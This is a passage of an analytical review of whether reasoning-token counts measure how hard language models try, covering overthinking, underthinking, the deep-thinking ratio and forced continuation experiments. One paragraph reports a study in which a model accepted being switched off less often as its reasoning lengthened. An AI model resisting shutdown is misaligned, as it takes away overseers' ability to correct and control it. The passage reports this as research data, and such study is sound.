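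*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compared token use on easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying, or with two and three numbers. Across three effort levels, the harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not reliably when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same asymmetry. A crude habit of writing more on anything that looks hard would not produce this asymmetry, but a subtler habit might, and the paper concludes that the model learned how to distribute its tokens during training. The paper also cites a study by Hu and colleagues of smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. These models still wrote long chains of thought, but the average correlation with human response time fell from 0.64 to 0.34, so models can evidently learn to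 write at length without learning which problems need it.

A more basic problem with using the correlation as evidence of effort is that it ignores scale. Dividing every token count by ten leaves it unchanged, so a model that did a tenth of the work it could have done on every problem would match human response times as well as a model that did all it could. The correlation shows that models and people rank problems in a similar order, which is sensitivity to difficulty. It doesn't measure effort, which concerns how much of the available work the model did. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports an average correlation (after a standard transformation) of 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. This flat result is what one should expect, though the test is weak because the effort setting hardly changed the token counts on some tasks.

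### Longer attempts at the same problem

Comparing only attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant. Wang (2026) did this in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, using data from de Varda and colleagues. Wang distinguishes registering difficulty (spending longer on harder problems) from allocating work (deciding how long to carry on once a problem turns out to be hard).

The main test used 400 grid puzzles of the ARC type and 4,091 human attempts at them. The models tended to use somewhat more tokens on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The same pattern appeared on a set of intuitive-reasoning problems. A third task, on relations between items, was a partial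 exception. Successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately, although a joint analysis still found a difference between them. This result is fragile because each model got only five to eight of those problems wrong.

The extra time people spent on successful attempts partly reflects extra work. The puzzle software logged every edit to the grid, and controlling for the number of edits roughly halved the link between time and success. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people left early while others worked hard and still failed. Staying longer on a given puzzle is therefore a reasonable but imperfect sign that a person tried harder.

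A model's long failure is harder to interpret. The model may have tried hard and failed, since a model that hasn't found the answer has a reason to go on. But some of the length is not work. Comparing traces of the same length on the relational task, Wang found that wrong ones repeated their own five-word sequences more often, by 7.4 percentage points, and a repeated phrase uses as many tokens as a new step. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so "failed attempts are longer" means that the models that failed a puzzle wrote more on it than the models that solved it, after allowing for how much each model usually writes. It doesn't show what one model would do if it attempted the same puzzle many times.

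### Wordy models

Token counts also differ between models because some models use more words to make the same point. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and output length for 37 combinations of model and effort level on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at max effort got 82.5 per cent right and averaged 83,585 tokens, 26.3 times as many as GPT-5.4 at medium, which got 82.0 per cent right with 3,177. Token counts can also differ widely between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens with 84.5 per cent accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 with 83.0 per cent.

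These ratios are probably larger than they would be on ordinary problems, because Du and colleagues kept only problems of middling difficulty and then picked those on which token use varied most between models. The headline comparison also inflates the gap by setting one model at max against another at medium. But the effort settings don't fully explain it, because GPT-5.5 at xhigh averaged 13,271 tokens, less than a sixth of DeepSeek's figure, and scored higher, at 90.0 per cent. Differences in how models split text into tokens matter little, since Du and colleagues put them at no more than 10 per cent. If token counts measured effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be trying more than six times as hard as a model set near its maximum. The more natural explanation is that the models differ in skill and style.

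Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, looked at how the extra words are organised. They gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From each chain of thought by an open model they extracted the claims it contained, such as which number goes in which cell, and linked every claim to the earlier claims it followed from. They then treated the reasoning as something that flows along these links from the starting claims to the end of the network, and measured how widely the flow spreads by its entropy, H. Their measure of efficiency is

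η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the network and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. Suppose that a chain of thought contains 100 claims and the solution takes ten. If the flow runs evenly through only ten claims, η is 1. If it spreads evenly over all 100, η is 0, and if it spreads evenly over about 32, η is 0.5.

On solved puzzles, the correlation between η and the token count was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A chain of thought may therefore be focused or diffuse whatever its length. This doesn't mean that token counts are unrelated to effort, because the formula for η deliberately cancels out the size of the network, so η should have little relation to length anyway. The method also relies on other language models to extract the claims and links. When the researchers checked 200 of the inferred steps by hand, 75.5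 per cent were fully correct.

Longer chains of thought also contained more checking relative to solving, with a correlation of 0.53. A model that tries harder takes on the demanding parts of a task, such as checking, so some of these tokens may be effort in the fullest sense. Others may repeatedly confirm claims that were never in doubt. Token counts rise with difficulty whether or not the extra tokens help. Kimi K2 averaged 10,602 tokens on the trivial puzzles, where it solved 77.1 per cent, and 61,307 on the hardest, where it solved 1 per cent.

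### One pass for every token

A token count measures fairly well how much computation a given model used. A typical language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model uses the final version to score possible next tokens. Every new token takes one more pass through the whole stack, whether it is "the" or the answer to an olympiad problem. The amount of arithmetic per token is therefore nearly fixed, though it rises gradually as the preceding text gets longer. Ten thousand tokens from one model take roughly ten times the computation of one thousand.

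The length of a chain of thought does not reliably show which of two different models did more computation, because larger models do more arithmetic for each token. Within the Qwen3.5 family, Du and colleagues found that the smallest model wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as the largest but got 21.5 per cent right, compared with 67.5 per cent for the largest. The smallest model has 9 billion parameters, while the largest has 397 billion but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The smallest therefore probably did about twice as much arithmetic in total.

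Even if a model can't work harder on one token than on another, the idea of effort may still make sense for single tokens, because predictions take different numbers of layers to settle. For some tokens, the prediction is in effect settled after a few layers, and the remaining layers do little. For others, it keeps changing almost to the last layer.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turn this difference into a measure of effort. A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Chen and colleagues apply the same conversion after every layer, as if the model had to answer early. For token t and layer l, this gives

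p_{t,l} = softmax(W h_{t,l})

where h_{t,l} is the hidden state and W is the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn a hidden state into scores. They then measure how far each layer's probabilities are from those of the last layer, L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_{t,l} = H((p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}) / 2) − ½ H(p_{t,L}) − ½ H(p_{t,l})

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. In bits, the divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no candidate word in common. The settling depth c_t is the first layer at which the divergence falls to a threshold g or below. A token is a deep-thinking token if it settles only in the last stretch of layers, which begins at layer ⌈ρL⌉, the product ρL rounded up. Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85, so in a model with 36 layers the stretch runs from layer 31 to layer 36. The deep-thinking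 ratio of a response with T tokens is the share that settle there:

DTR = (number of tokens with c_t ≥ ⌈ρL⌉) / T

Suppose a model has ten layers, and layers 9 and 10 make up the last stretch. It writes "the sum is 17", with each word as one token. For the number, only "17" and "16" are serious candidates. The last layer gives "17" a probability of 0.9 and "16" a probability of 0.1, while layer 8 gives the reverse. Averaging the two layers' probabilities gives 0.5 for each candidate, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each layer's own entropy is 0.469 bits. The divergence at layer 8 is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, just above the threshold. At layer 9, the probabilities are 0.6 for "17" and 0.4 for "16", and the divergence drops to 0.09. If the earlier layers were at least as far off as layer 8, the token settles at layer 9 and counts as deep-thinking. If "the", "sum" and "is" settle at layers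 2, 6 and 3, one token in four is deep-thinking, a ratio of 0.25.

This example follows the pattern Chen and colleagues observed in gpt-oss-120b. Function words and stock phrases settled in early layers, while results after an operator such as "+" or "=" settled in late ones. An answer already in the text tended to settle in earlier layers when the model wrote it again. Counting deep-thinking tokens therefore has an advantage over counting all tokens, because repeating a result adds much less to the deep-thinking count than to the length.

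Chen and colleagues' definition of settling is looser than they intended. They use the lowest divergence reached so far, but this doesn't change the layer at which the divergence first crosses the threshold. A token whose prediction briefly comes close to the final one at layer 4, moves away, and returns at layer 35 therefore counts as settled at layer 4.

### What the ratio predicts

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on eight model variants: the two gpt-oss models at three effort levels each, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They drew 25 responses to each question in three competition mathematics benchmarks and the science test GPQA Diamond. For each variant on each benchmark, they sorted the responses by ratio into five equal bins, averaged the accuracy in each bin, and calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy. They did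 the same with the token count and several measures of the model's confidence.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy over 32 pairings |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures | 0.605 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

Accuracy tended to fall with response length and rise with the ratio. It rose with token count in only three pairings, all of them gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where responses are short. This would fit an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with length and then falls.

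The ratio had a negative correlation in two pairings, both on the mathematics competition AIME 2024: −0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Several positive correlations were weak, including 0.161 for gpt-oss-20b at medium on AIME 2025 and 0.305 for gpt-oss-120b at low on HMMT 2025. With only five bins, even a strong correlation can arise by chance. A single correlation over five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 12 of the 32 do. That threshold is rough here because Chen and colleagues averaged over 30 repetitions. Averaging within bins also removes most of the variation between individual responses, so the ratio can have a correlation of 0.9 across bins and still be only weakly related to whether any one response succeeds.

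Difficulty probably explains part of the result. As Chen and colleagues describe the procedure, the bins mix responses to different questions. Hard questions draw long responses and many wrong answers, so length would go with failure even if it never hurt a response. Their second experiment avoids this by choosing among responses to the same question. They drew 48 responses to each question from gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, kept half of them, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, keeping the longest half gave 86.7 per cent and keeping the shortest half gave 87.3 per cent, so length was almost no help in choosing responses. Keeping the half with the highest ratio gave 94.7 per cent, against 92.7 per cent for a vote of all 48. That gain is less than one problem out of 30, but selecting by ratio did at least as well as the full vote on all four benchmarks, with about half the tokens.

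### Trying hard and failing

Chen and colleagues call the ratio a measure of thinking effort, but their evidence is that it predicts correct answers. The difference matters most to a tester trying to explain a failure, because a measure that matched success perfectly would make every failure look like low effort. The closer the ratio comes to its developers' ideal of matching success, the less useful it is for identifying cases where a model tried hard and still failed.

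Chen and colleagues also used accuracy to choose the measure itself. They tried three ways of comparing layers and chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it correlated best with accuracy. With the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation on AIME 2025 was −0.698, so more effort, as they define it, would have gone with lower accuracy. They similarly chose the value of the threshold g that gave the most robust positive trend.

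Effort usually helps, so a good measure of effort should predict success on average, and the ratio's performance on responses to the same question is some support for it. But many other things predict success, including skill, luck and a model's confidence in its own words. Self-certainty did nearly as well as the ratio in the first experiment, and few people would call it effort. Better evidence for the ratio would come from cases in which effort varies and success doesn't. A tester could choose problems that a model never solves, instruct it to guess in half the runs and to try hard in the rest, and check whether the ratio differs between the two halves.

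The closest evidence that Chen and colleagues report counts against the ratio as a measure of total effort. When they raised the effort level of gpt-oss-120b, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell on both benchmarks they examined. They suggest that at a higher level the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each one needs less revision. They also caution that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between settings of one model. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the ratio measures intensity per token rather than the amount of work. A person who walks for six hours makes more effort in total than one who sprints for ten seconds, though much less per second.

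In one of the paper's own examples, a geometry problem from AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b at medium effort produced a correct response of 3,725 tokens with a deep-thinking ratio of 19.0 per cent and a wrong one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9 per cent. By the ratio, the correct response involved more effort. But multiplying the ratio by the length gives about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct response and about 3,850 in the wrong one, so by that count the model did more than five times as much deep thinking when it failed. In the wrong response, the model ran into equations it couldn't resolve, complained of limited time and then submitted a number it called a placeholder. Neither the ratio nor the count shows both that the attempt was long and that it ended in a guess.

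### Length set in advance

The length of a chain of thought is an even less direct sign of effort if the model sets it before it starts reasoning. Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, report evidence that reasoning models plan how long they will reason, and look inside the models for the mechanism that controls this. They start from the observations that models tend to use more reasoning tokens on harder questions and that, with suitable training, a model can aim for a number of tokens stated in the prompt. Earlier work had found that a language model writing a poem may plan its rhymes several lines ahead.

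On this view, the length of a chain of thought partly reflects the model's forecast of how much work the problem will need. A pupil who thinks a question is easy and gives it only a minute may fail because they misjudged it, even if they were willing to work harder. Similarly, a model could write little on a problem that seems easier than it is, and its short response would look just like that of a model that had given up.

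The forecast cannot be very firm, however. The two responses to the geometry problem came from the same model at the same setting, and one was more than seven times as long as the other. Much of that difference must have arisen after the model finished reading the question. Some of it may arise early in the response. In the voting experiment, Chen and colleagues could choose good responses by calculating the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, and on AIME 2025 this worked as well as using the whole response (94.7 per cent against 94.0). Fifty tokens is barely enough to restate a competition problem, so the ratio at that point can hardly measure how hard the model went on to try.

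## When does more thinking make answers worse?

On one geometry problem, gpt-oss-120b's wrong response was more than seven times as long as its right one. The extra reasoning may have caused the error, but a model that is stuck also writes more, so the length may be a symptom of the failure. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning past the point where it helps, and the term covers two different problems. A model may write far more than it needs and still answer correctly, which wastes tokens, or it may reason its way out of a correct answer, which lowers accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, combines the two by defining overthinking as redundant reasoning that degrades performance. Only the loss of accuracy is evidence against the idea that a model does better when it tries harder, and it is much more difficult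 to establish than wasted tokens.

### Wasted tokens

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, an early study by Xingyu Chen and colleagues (December 2024), dealt mainly with waste. It found that reasoning models wrote far more than ordinary models on simple sums but were little more accurate. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, by Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), found the same pattern in 14 open models. On simple questions, thinking took five to twenty times as long as answering directly, with little or no gain. Zhang and colleagues then made the questions harder step by step. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B, their largest model, with and without thinking.

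| Questions | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Words without | Words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first grade | 97.4 | 100.0 | 47 | 320 |
| Arithmetic, GSM8K (harder school problems) | 74.8 | 91.5 | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only in a "narrow middle ground", because it is wasted on easy tasks and makes no difference on tasks beyond the model's capacity. Their results support the claim about easy tasks. The other claim is doubtful, because the largest gain in the table, nearly 37 points, comes on the hardest questions. The model still failed more than half of those, but far fewer than it did without thinking.

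They also estimate that about 80 per cent of the extra computation on GSM8K was wasted, because it was spent on questions that the model already got right without thinking. But it was wasted only in hindsight, just as someone who checks ten sums and finds one mistake didn't know beforehand which nine checks to skip.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives models lower scores for thinking longer on easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Generated questions were kept only if an ordinary model answered them correctly eight times out of eight. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores 0.75 after 250 thinking tokens and 0 after 1,000. With thinking switched on, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 97.4 to 71.3, while its accuracy rose from 97.4 to 99.3 per cent. In the main results, all four models tested both with and without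 thinking were more accurate on the easy questions with it, by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points. The benchmark is good evidence that models use more tokens than they need, but it doesn't show that the extra tokens make answers worse.

### Many answers to the same question

Testing whether length reduces accuracy requires comparing responses to the same question. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten responses to each question from two small reasoning models, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest and calculated the average accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy followed an inverted U, rising with length to a peak at the second- or fourth-shortest response and then falling. In the fourth combination, the shortest responses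 were the most accurate.

These patterns don't show that length caused the errors, because nobody set the length of each response in advance. A run that makes an early mistake may go on longer because its results no longer fit together. Su and colleagues also cut every response off at 8,000 tokens. Wrong responses on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens for both models, so many of them probably hit the cap before reaching an answer. Truncation may therefore partly explain the fall on the right of the curve, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

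Their second experiment did change response length, by training the models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was correct. Average length fell by roughly 30 to 60 per cent, and accuracy fluctuated without dropping much. If long reasoning had been causing a large share of the errors, accuracy should have risen noticeably. This suggests the extra reasoning was mostly unnecessary rather than harmful, although much of the reduction came from wrong responses, which were longer to begin with.

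### Asking for more thinking

A causal claim is easier to defend when the tester decides how long the model should think. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. "Inverse scaling" means that performance falls as a resource grows, in this case the tokens a model spends on reasoning. The researchers asked models for different amounts of reasoning, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" together with a number of tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings. They also let reasoning length vary naturally, drawing five responses per question and ranking them by length.

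The simplest task in Gema and colleagues' study describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but one to five irrelevant snippets, such as statements about probability, separate the description from the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning lengthened, and to about 80 per cent when the snippets were Python code. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the Python version. DeepSeek-R1 showed no decline on the probability version when the researchers set its reasoning budget. When they left the length to the model, however, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70 per cent for its shortest responses to 30 per cent for its longest.

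Another version makes a trivial question look like a famous puzzle. One item says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on such items when asked to reason more. Their reasoning often named the paradox and then applied its solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

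In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours predict grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Other models showed mixed trends. Giving the models a few solved examples largely removed the problem.

The results were least consistent on zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what. In the natural experiment, longer responses were less accurate for all three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. When they requested a particular length, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, and o3's varied only within the margin of error.

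Gema and colleagues also asked the models questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers at first and in 47 per cent with long reasoning, while o3's figure rose from 72 to 76 per cent. They picked this question set for its clear trend, and most of the other 14 safety sets showed flat or noisy results. The answers also express attitudes, so the change can't count as a loss of correctness.

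The experiments with requested lengths show that asking a model to think more makes its answers worse on some tasks. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, because Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such failures, and the same models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The requests also changed the wording of the prompt, and actual length followed the requested length only modestly, so some of the effect may come from the instruction rather than the extra reasoning. The models date from the first half of 2025, and on *Argo-Bench* the newer OpenAI and Claude models improved with each increase in effort.

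Training can also change the pattern. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, but that reasoning improved accuracy after training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning process. Accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

### Forcing a model to continue

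A tester can control length more tightly by intervening when the model tries to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model tried to end its reasoning, their software replaced the end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after "Wait" and found three. This design supports causal claims well because everything before "Wait" is the same whether or not the word is inserted.

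Forcing the model to keep thinking in this way raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six insertions, and stopping the model from finishing too many times could send it into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found less benefit. Appending "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. On most problems, the model hardly changed its answers and often repeated earlier ones. On others, it switched back and forth between answers, so its score depended on when the tester let it stop.

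Forced continuation therefore gives no evidence that more thinking generally makes answers worse. It is also an awkward test of effort. If effort means how much work a model does when it is free to do more or less, tokens that software forces it to produce hardly count. The added word "Wait" may also suggest to the model that its answer was wrong.

### Losing a correct answer

The direct way to detect harmful overthinking is to check whether a model had the right answer partway through a run and then lost it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each chain of thought at its line breaks. After every step, they cut the reasoning off, added a sentence announcing that the answer had just become clear, and made the model answer. They then found the first step at which this answer was correct. They called the reasoning after that step verbose overthinking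 if the model's own final answer was also correct, and harmful overthinking if it was wrong.

Longer reasoning often turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 got 58.3 per cent right when it reasoned to its natural end. Stopping each run at its first correct step would have given 91.7 per cent, after an average of 30 steps instead of 373. On the science test GPQA, stopping this way would have raised the score from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent.

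These gains are less impressive than they seem, because Caldarella and colleagues needed the answer key to find the stopping points. Their "optimal" score is the share of questions on which the model gave the right answer at one or more steps, so the gap between the two scores equals the harmful rate by definition. A model that answered A, B, C and D in turn would get a perfect "optimal" score on a four-option test, and some of the first correct answers on any multiple-choice test must be lucky.

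Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple choice, yet harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions (24 per cent, against 11 per cent on multiple choice). This is a good argument against blind guessing as the explanation, especially on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It is weaker when a model has narrowed the answer to two or three candidates but has no good reason yet to prefer the right one, because the model would then stop at the right answer only by luck, whatever the format.

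Caldarella and colleagues tried a fairer test, a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer key. It ended each run once the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 66.5 | 17.2 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged answers | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged answers | 63.2 | 5.1 |

Stopping early saved many steps but lowered accuracy a little. On average, then, the later reasoning in these runs corrected more answers than it spoiled, though it certainly spoiled some. The probability that a model still had the right answer fell to about 0.2 100 steps after that answer first appeared. Most runs finished long before then, so this figure describes an unusual minority in which the model was probably unsure.

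### Why longer reasoning might fail

One explanation is that every step brings a fresh chance of error. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, describe a model of this kind by Yuyang Wu and colleagues. In its simplest form, the chance of a mistake in one step is

E = T / (N M)

where T is the difficulty of the task, N the number of steps and M the model's capability. Splitting a task into more steps makes each step easier. Suppose, though, that each step also carries a fixed 1 per cent risk of a slip, that every step must be right, and that T/M is 0.5. The chance of success is then 49.5 per cent with one step, 56 per cent with five, 49 per cent with 20 and 37 per cent with 50. The result is an inverted U, with its peak where the benefit of smaller steps no longer outweighs the added risk.

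Guo and colleagues propose that the risk per step itself grows as the reasoning lengthens. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of the text so far, and they argue that attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows, so the model loses track of earlier results. Their error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ d / L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention decays and L is the number of steps over which it stays usable. With their illustrative values, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of getting m steps right is then at most

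exp(−m ε₀ − γ m (m + 1) / (2L))

On puzzles that require applying a sequence of rearrangements exactly, GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of those needing ten operations, 34 per cent of those needing 30, and under 10 per cent beyond 50. With a starting error of 2 per cent, the formula gives 77, 34 and 10 per cent. A constant error rate chosen to match the formula at 22 steps, where both give 50 per cent, would produce 73, 39 and 21 per cent. The two accounts differ most on long problems. The good fit isn't independent confirmation, because Guo and colleagues estimated the error rates from the same kind of curve.

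The attention account also has gaps. By Guo and colleagues' own account, the growing diffuseness they measured explains only about 11 per cent of the rise in error that the formula needs, and they attribute the rest to a loss of focus on key tokens that they did not measure. More importantly, a puzzle with 30 operations is harder than one with ten, so the falling curve doesn't show that thinking longer about the same puzzle makes the answer worse. Guo and colleagues write that extended reasoning causes the failures, yet accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points when they encouraged models to reason at greater length. The experiment is better evidence for a limit that extra thinking can't overcome, at least on tasks that demand exact tracking. Giving the models tools that did the tracking raised accuracy from 17–42 per cent to 76–94 per cent.

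Distraction is a third explanation, and it fits the fruit-counting results best. Gema and colleagues found that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. In its reasoning, a model would consider the simple answer and then go back to the irrelevant details. The zebra puzzles contained misleading clues in the three smaller grid sizes but not in the largest, and o3 clearly improved with more requested reasoning only on the largest. If errors accumulated with each step, more reasoning should have hurt most on the largest grids. But those grids also leave the most room for reasoning to help, so this evidence is not conclusive.

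Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify how runs lost their correct answers. On tasks with images, most losses came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and arithmetic slips were not the main cause for any pairing of model and benchmark. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched its answer to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase. This case does not fit well with the idea that one slip ruins all the reasoning after it, because the model still had the information it needed to answer correctly.

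### When trying harder spoils success

Someone who can dance well may stumble if she thinks about each step, but she still has the ability to dance. Claude Opus 4 looks similar when it counts fruit. It has the ability, since it is nearly always right with little thought, yet on some questions it would not succeed if it tried harder. The conditional analysis of ability therefore seems to be wrong here if trying means working as hard as possible.

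Harding and Sharadin's definition covers this case because it lets the tester look for the most favourable conditions, which here include asking the model not to think. But a tester who raises the effort level, sees the model still fail and concludes that it lacks the ability may be wrong, because a lower level might have produced a correct answer. The tester should therefore try both higher and lower levels.

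The repair by Mandelkern and his co-authors leads to the same conclusion. It requires only that someone would succeed by trying some action practically available to them. The dancer could try to follow the music, and the model could try to answer at once. But the repair needs a limit on which actions count. Anyone can turn a safe's dial to the right combination, and would open the safe by trying that, though someone who doesn't know the combination can't open it in the sense that matters to the owner.

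Qwen3's 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025 is a poor measure of what it can do, because it comes from stopping the model at its first correct step, and only someone with the answer key knows when that is. A low effort level is a fair basis for a claim about ability if the tester chose it in advance for a whole class of questions, since that choice doesn't depend on the answers. Choosing the best level for each question after marking the results would require the answer key.

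It is also doubtful that Claude Opus 4 was trying harder to count the fruit. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying requires that irrelevant changes not affect the output. If a model's answer shifts when somebody adds a sentence about probability, the best explanation may be that it has started working on a different problem. A model that solves the birthday paradox when asked how many rooms there are has stopped trying to answer the tester's question, rather than spoiled its attempt by trying too hard. Its wrong answer therefore doesn't refute a conditional claim about what happens when it tries.

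A model would be like the dancer if it stayed on the question, worked more because someone asked it to, and did worse as a result. The zebra puzzles are the closest candidate, since the longest responses stuck to the puzzle but kept testing hypotheses and second-guessing sound deductions. In the natural experiment, though, the models may have doubted their deductions because they were stuck. When asked for specific lengths, DeepSeek-R1 did become less accurate, but Gema and colleagues class that trend as noisy, meaning that the confidence intervals overlap.

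## Do models give up on hard problems or run out of room?

Some failures look like the reverse of overthinking. A model drops an approach that would have worked, or ends its response with the problem unsolved. It may have tried too little or lacked room for a full answer. In 2025 researchers debated these two explanations, mostly using an old puzzle whose solution length is easy to calculate.

### Dropping a promising line

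Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, use "underthinking" to mean switching often between lines of thought without following a promising one far enough to reach the answer. They mainly studied two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. Another model divided each response into lines of thought by finding phrases such as "alternatively" and judging whether each marked a real change of approach. On average, wrong responses contained 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched lines of thought 418 per cent more often. A tester who measured effort by token count would therefore rank these underthinking responses among the most effortful.

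Frequent switching could also mean that the model had no idea how to solve the problem, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned lines of thought would have led to the answer. They gave the problem, one line of thought and the correct answer to two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each judge tried to finish the line and rated its confidence, out of 2, that the problem could be solved that way. A line counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2. By this test, over 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct line.

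That figure may be too high. The judges saw the answer, so they may have accepted lines of reasoning that the original model could not have finished. In a check on 90 AIME problems, the method also accepted 18 per cent of the lines that had ended in a wrong answer. If such mistakes were independent, a response with ten lines that all led to wrong answers would have an 87 per cent chance of having at least one accepted. One response that Wang and colleagues print has 25 lines.

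Their underthinking score has the same weakness, because it depends on where the judges find the first correct line. For each wrong response it is

1 − T̂ / T

where T is the length of the response and T̂ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct line. A response with no correct line scores 0. In the response with 25 lines, the first line was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gives a score of about 0.95. The model spent the other 7,270 tokens on other approaches and then guessed.

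Wang and colleagues also made switching between lines of thought less likely. During the first 600 tokens of each line, they subtracted 3 from the scores of tokens such as "alternatively". At a temperature of 1, this divides the odds of writing such a token by about 20.

| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Switching tokens before | Switching tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
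| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, hardest MATH problems | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's outputs, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, so some switches probably kept the model from reaching the answer. But the largest gain came where switching fell least, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point when its switching fell by more than half. It probably made most of its switches because it was stuck. A prompt asking DeepSeek-R1 not to give up on ideas halfway had little effect on its switching, and its accuracy slipped to 72.4 per cent.

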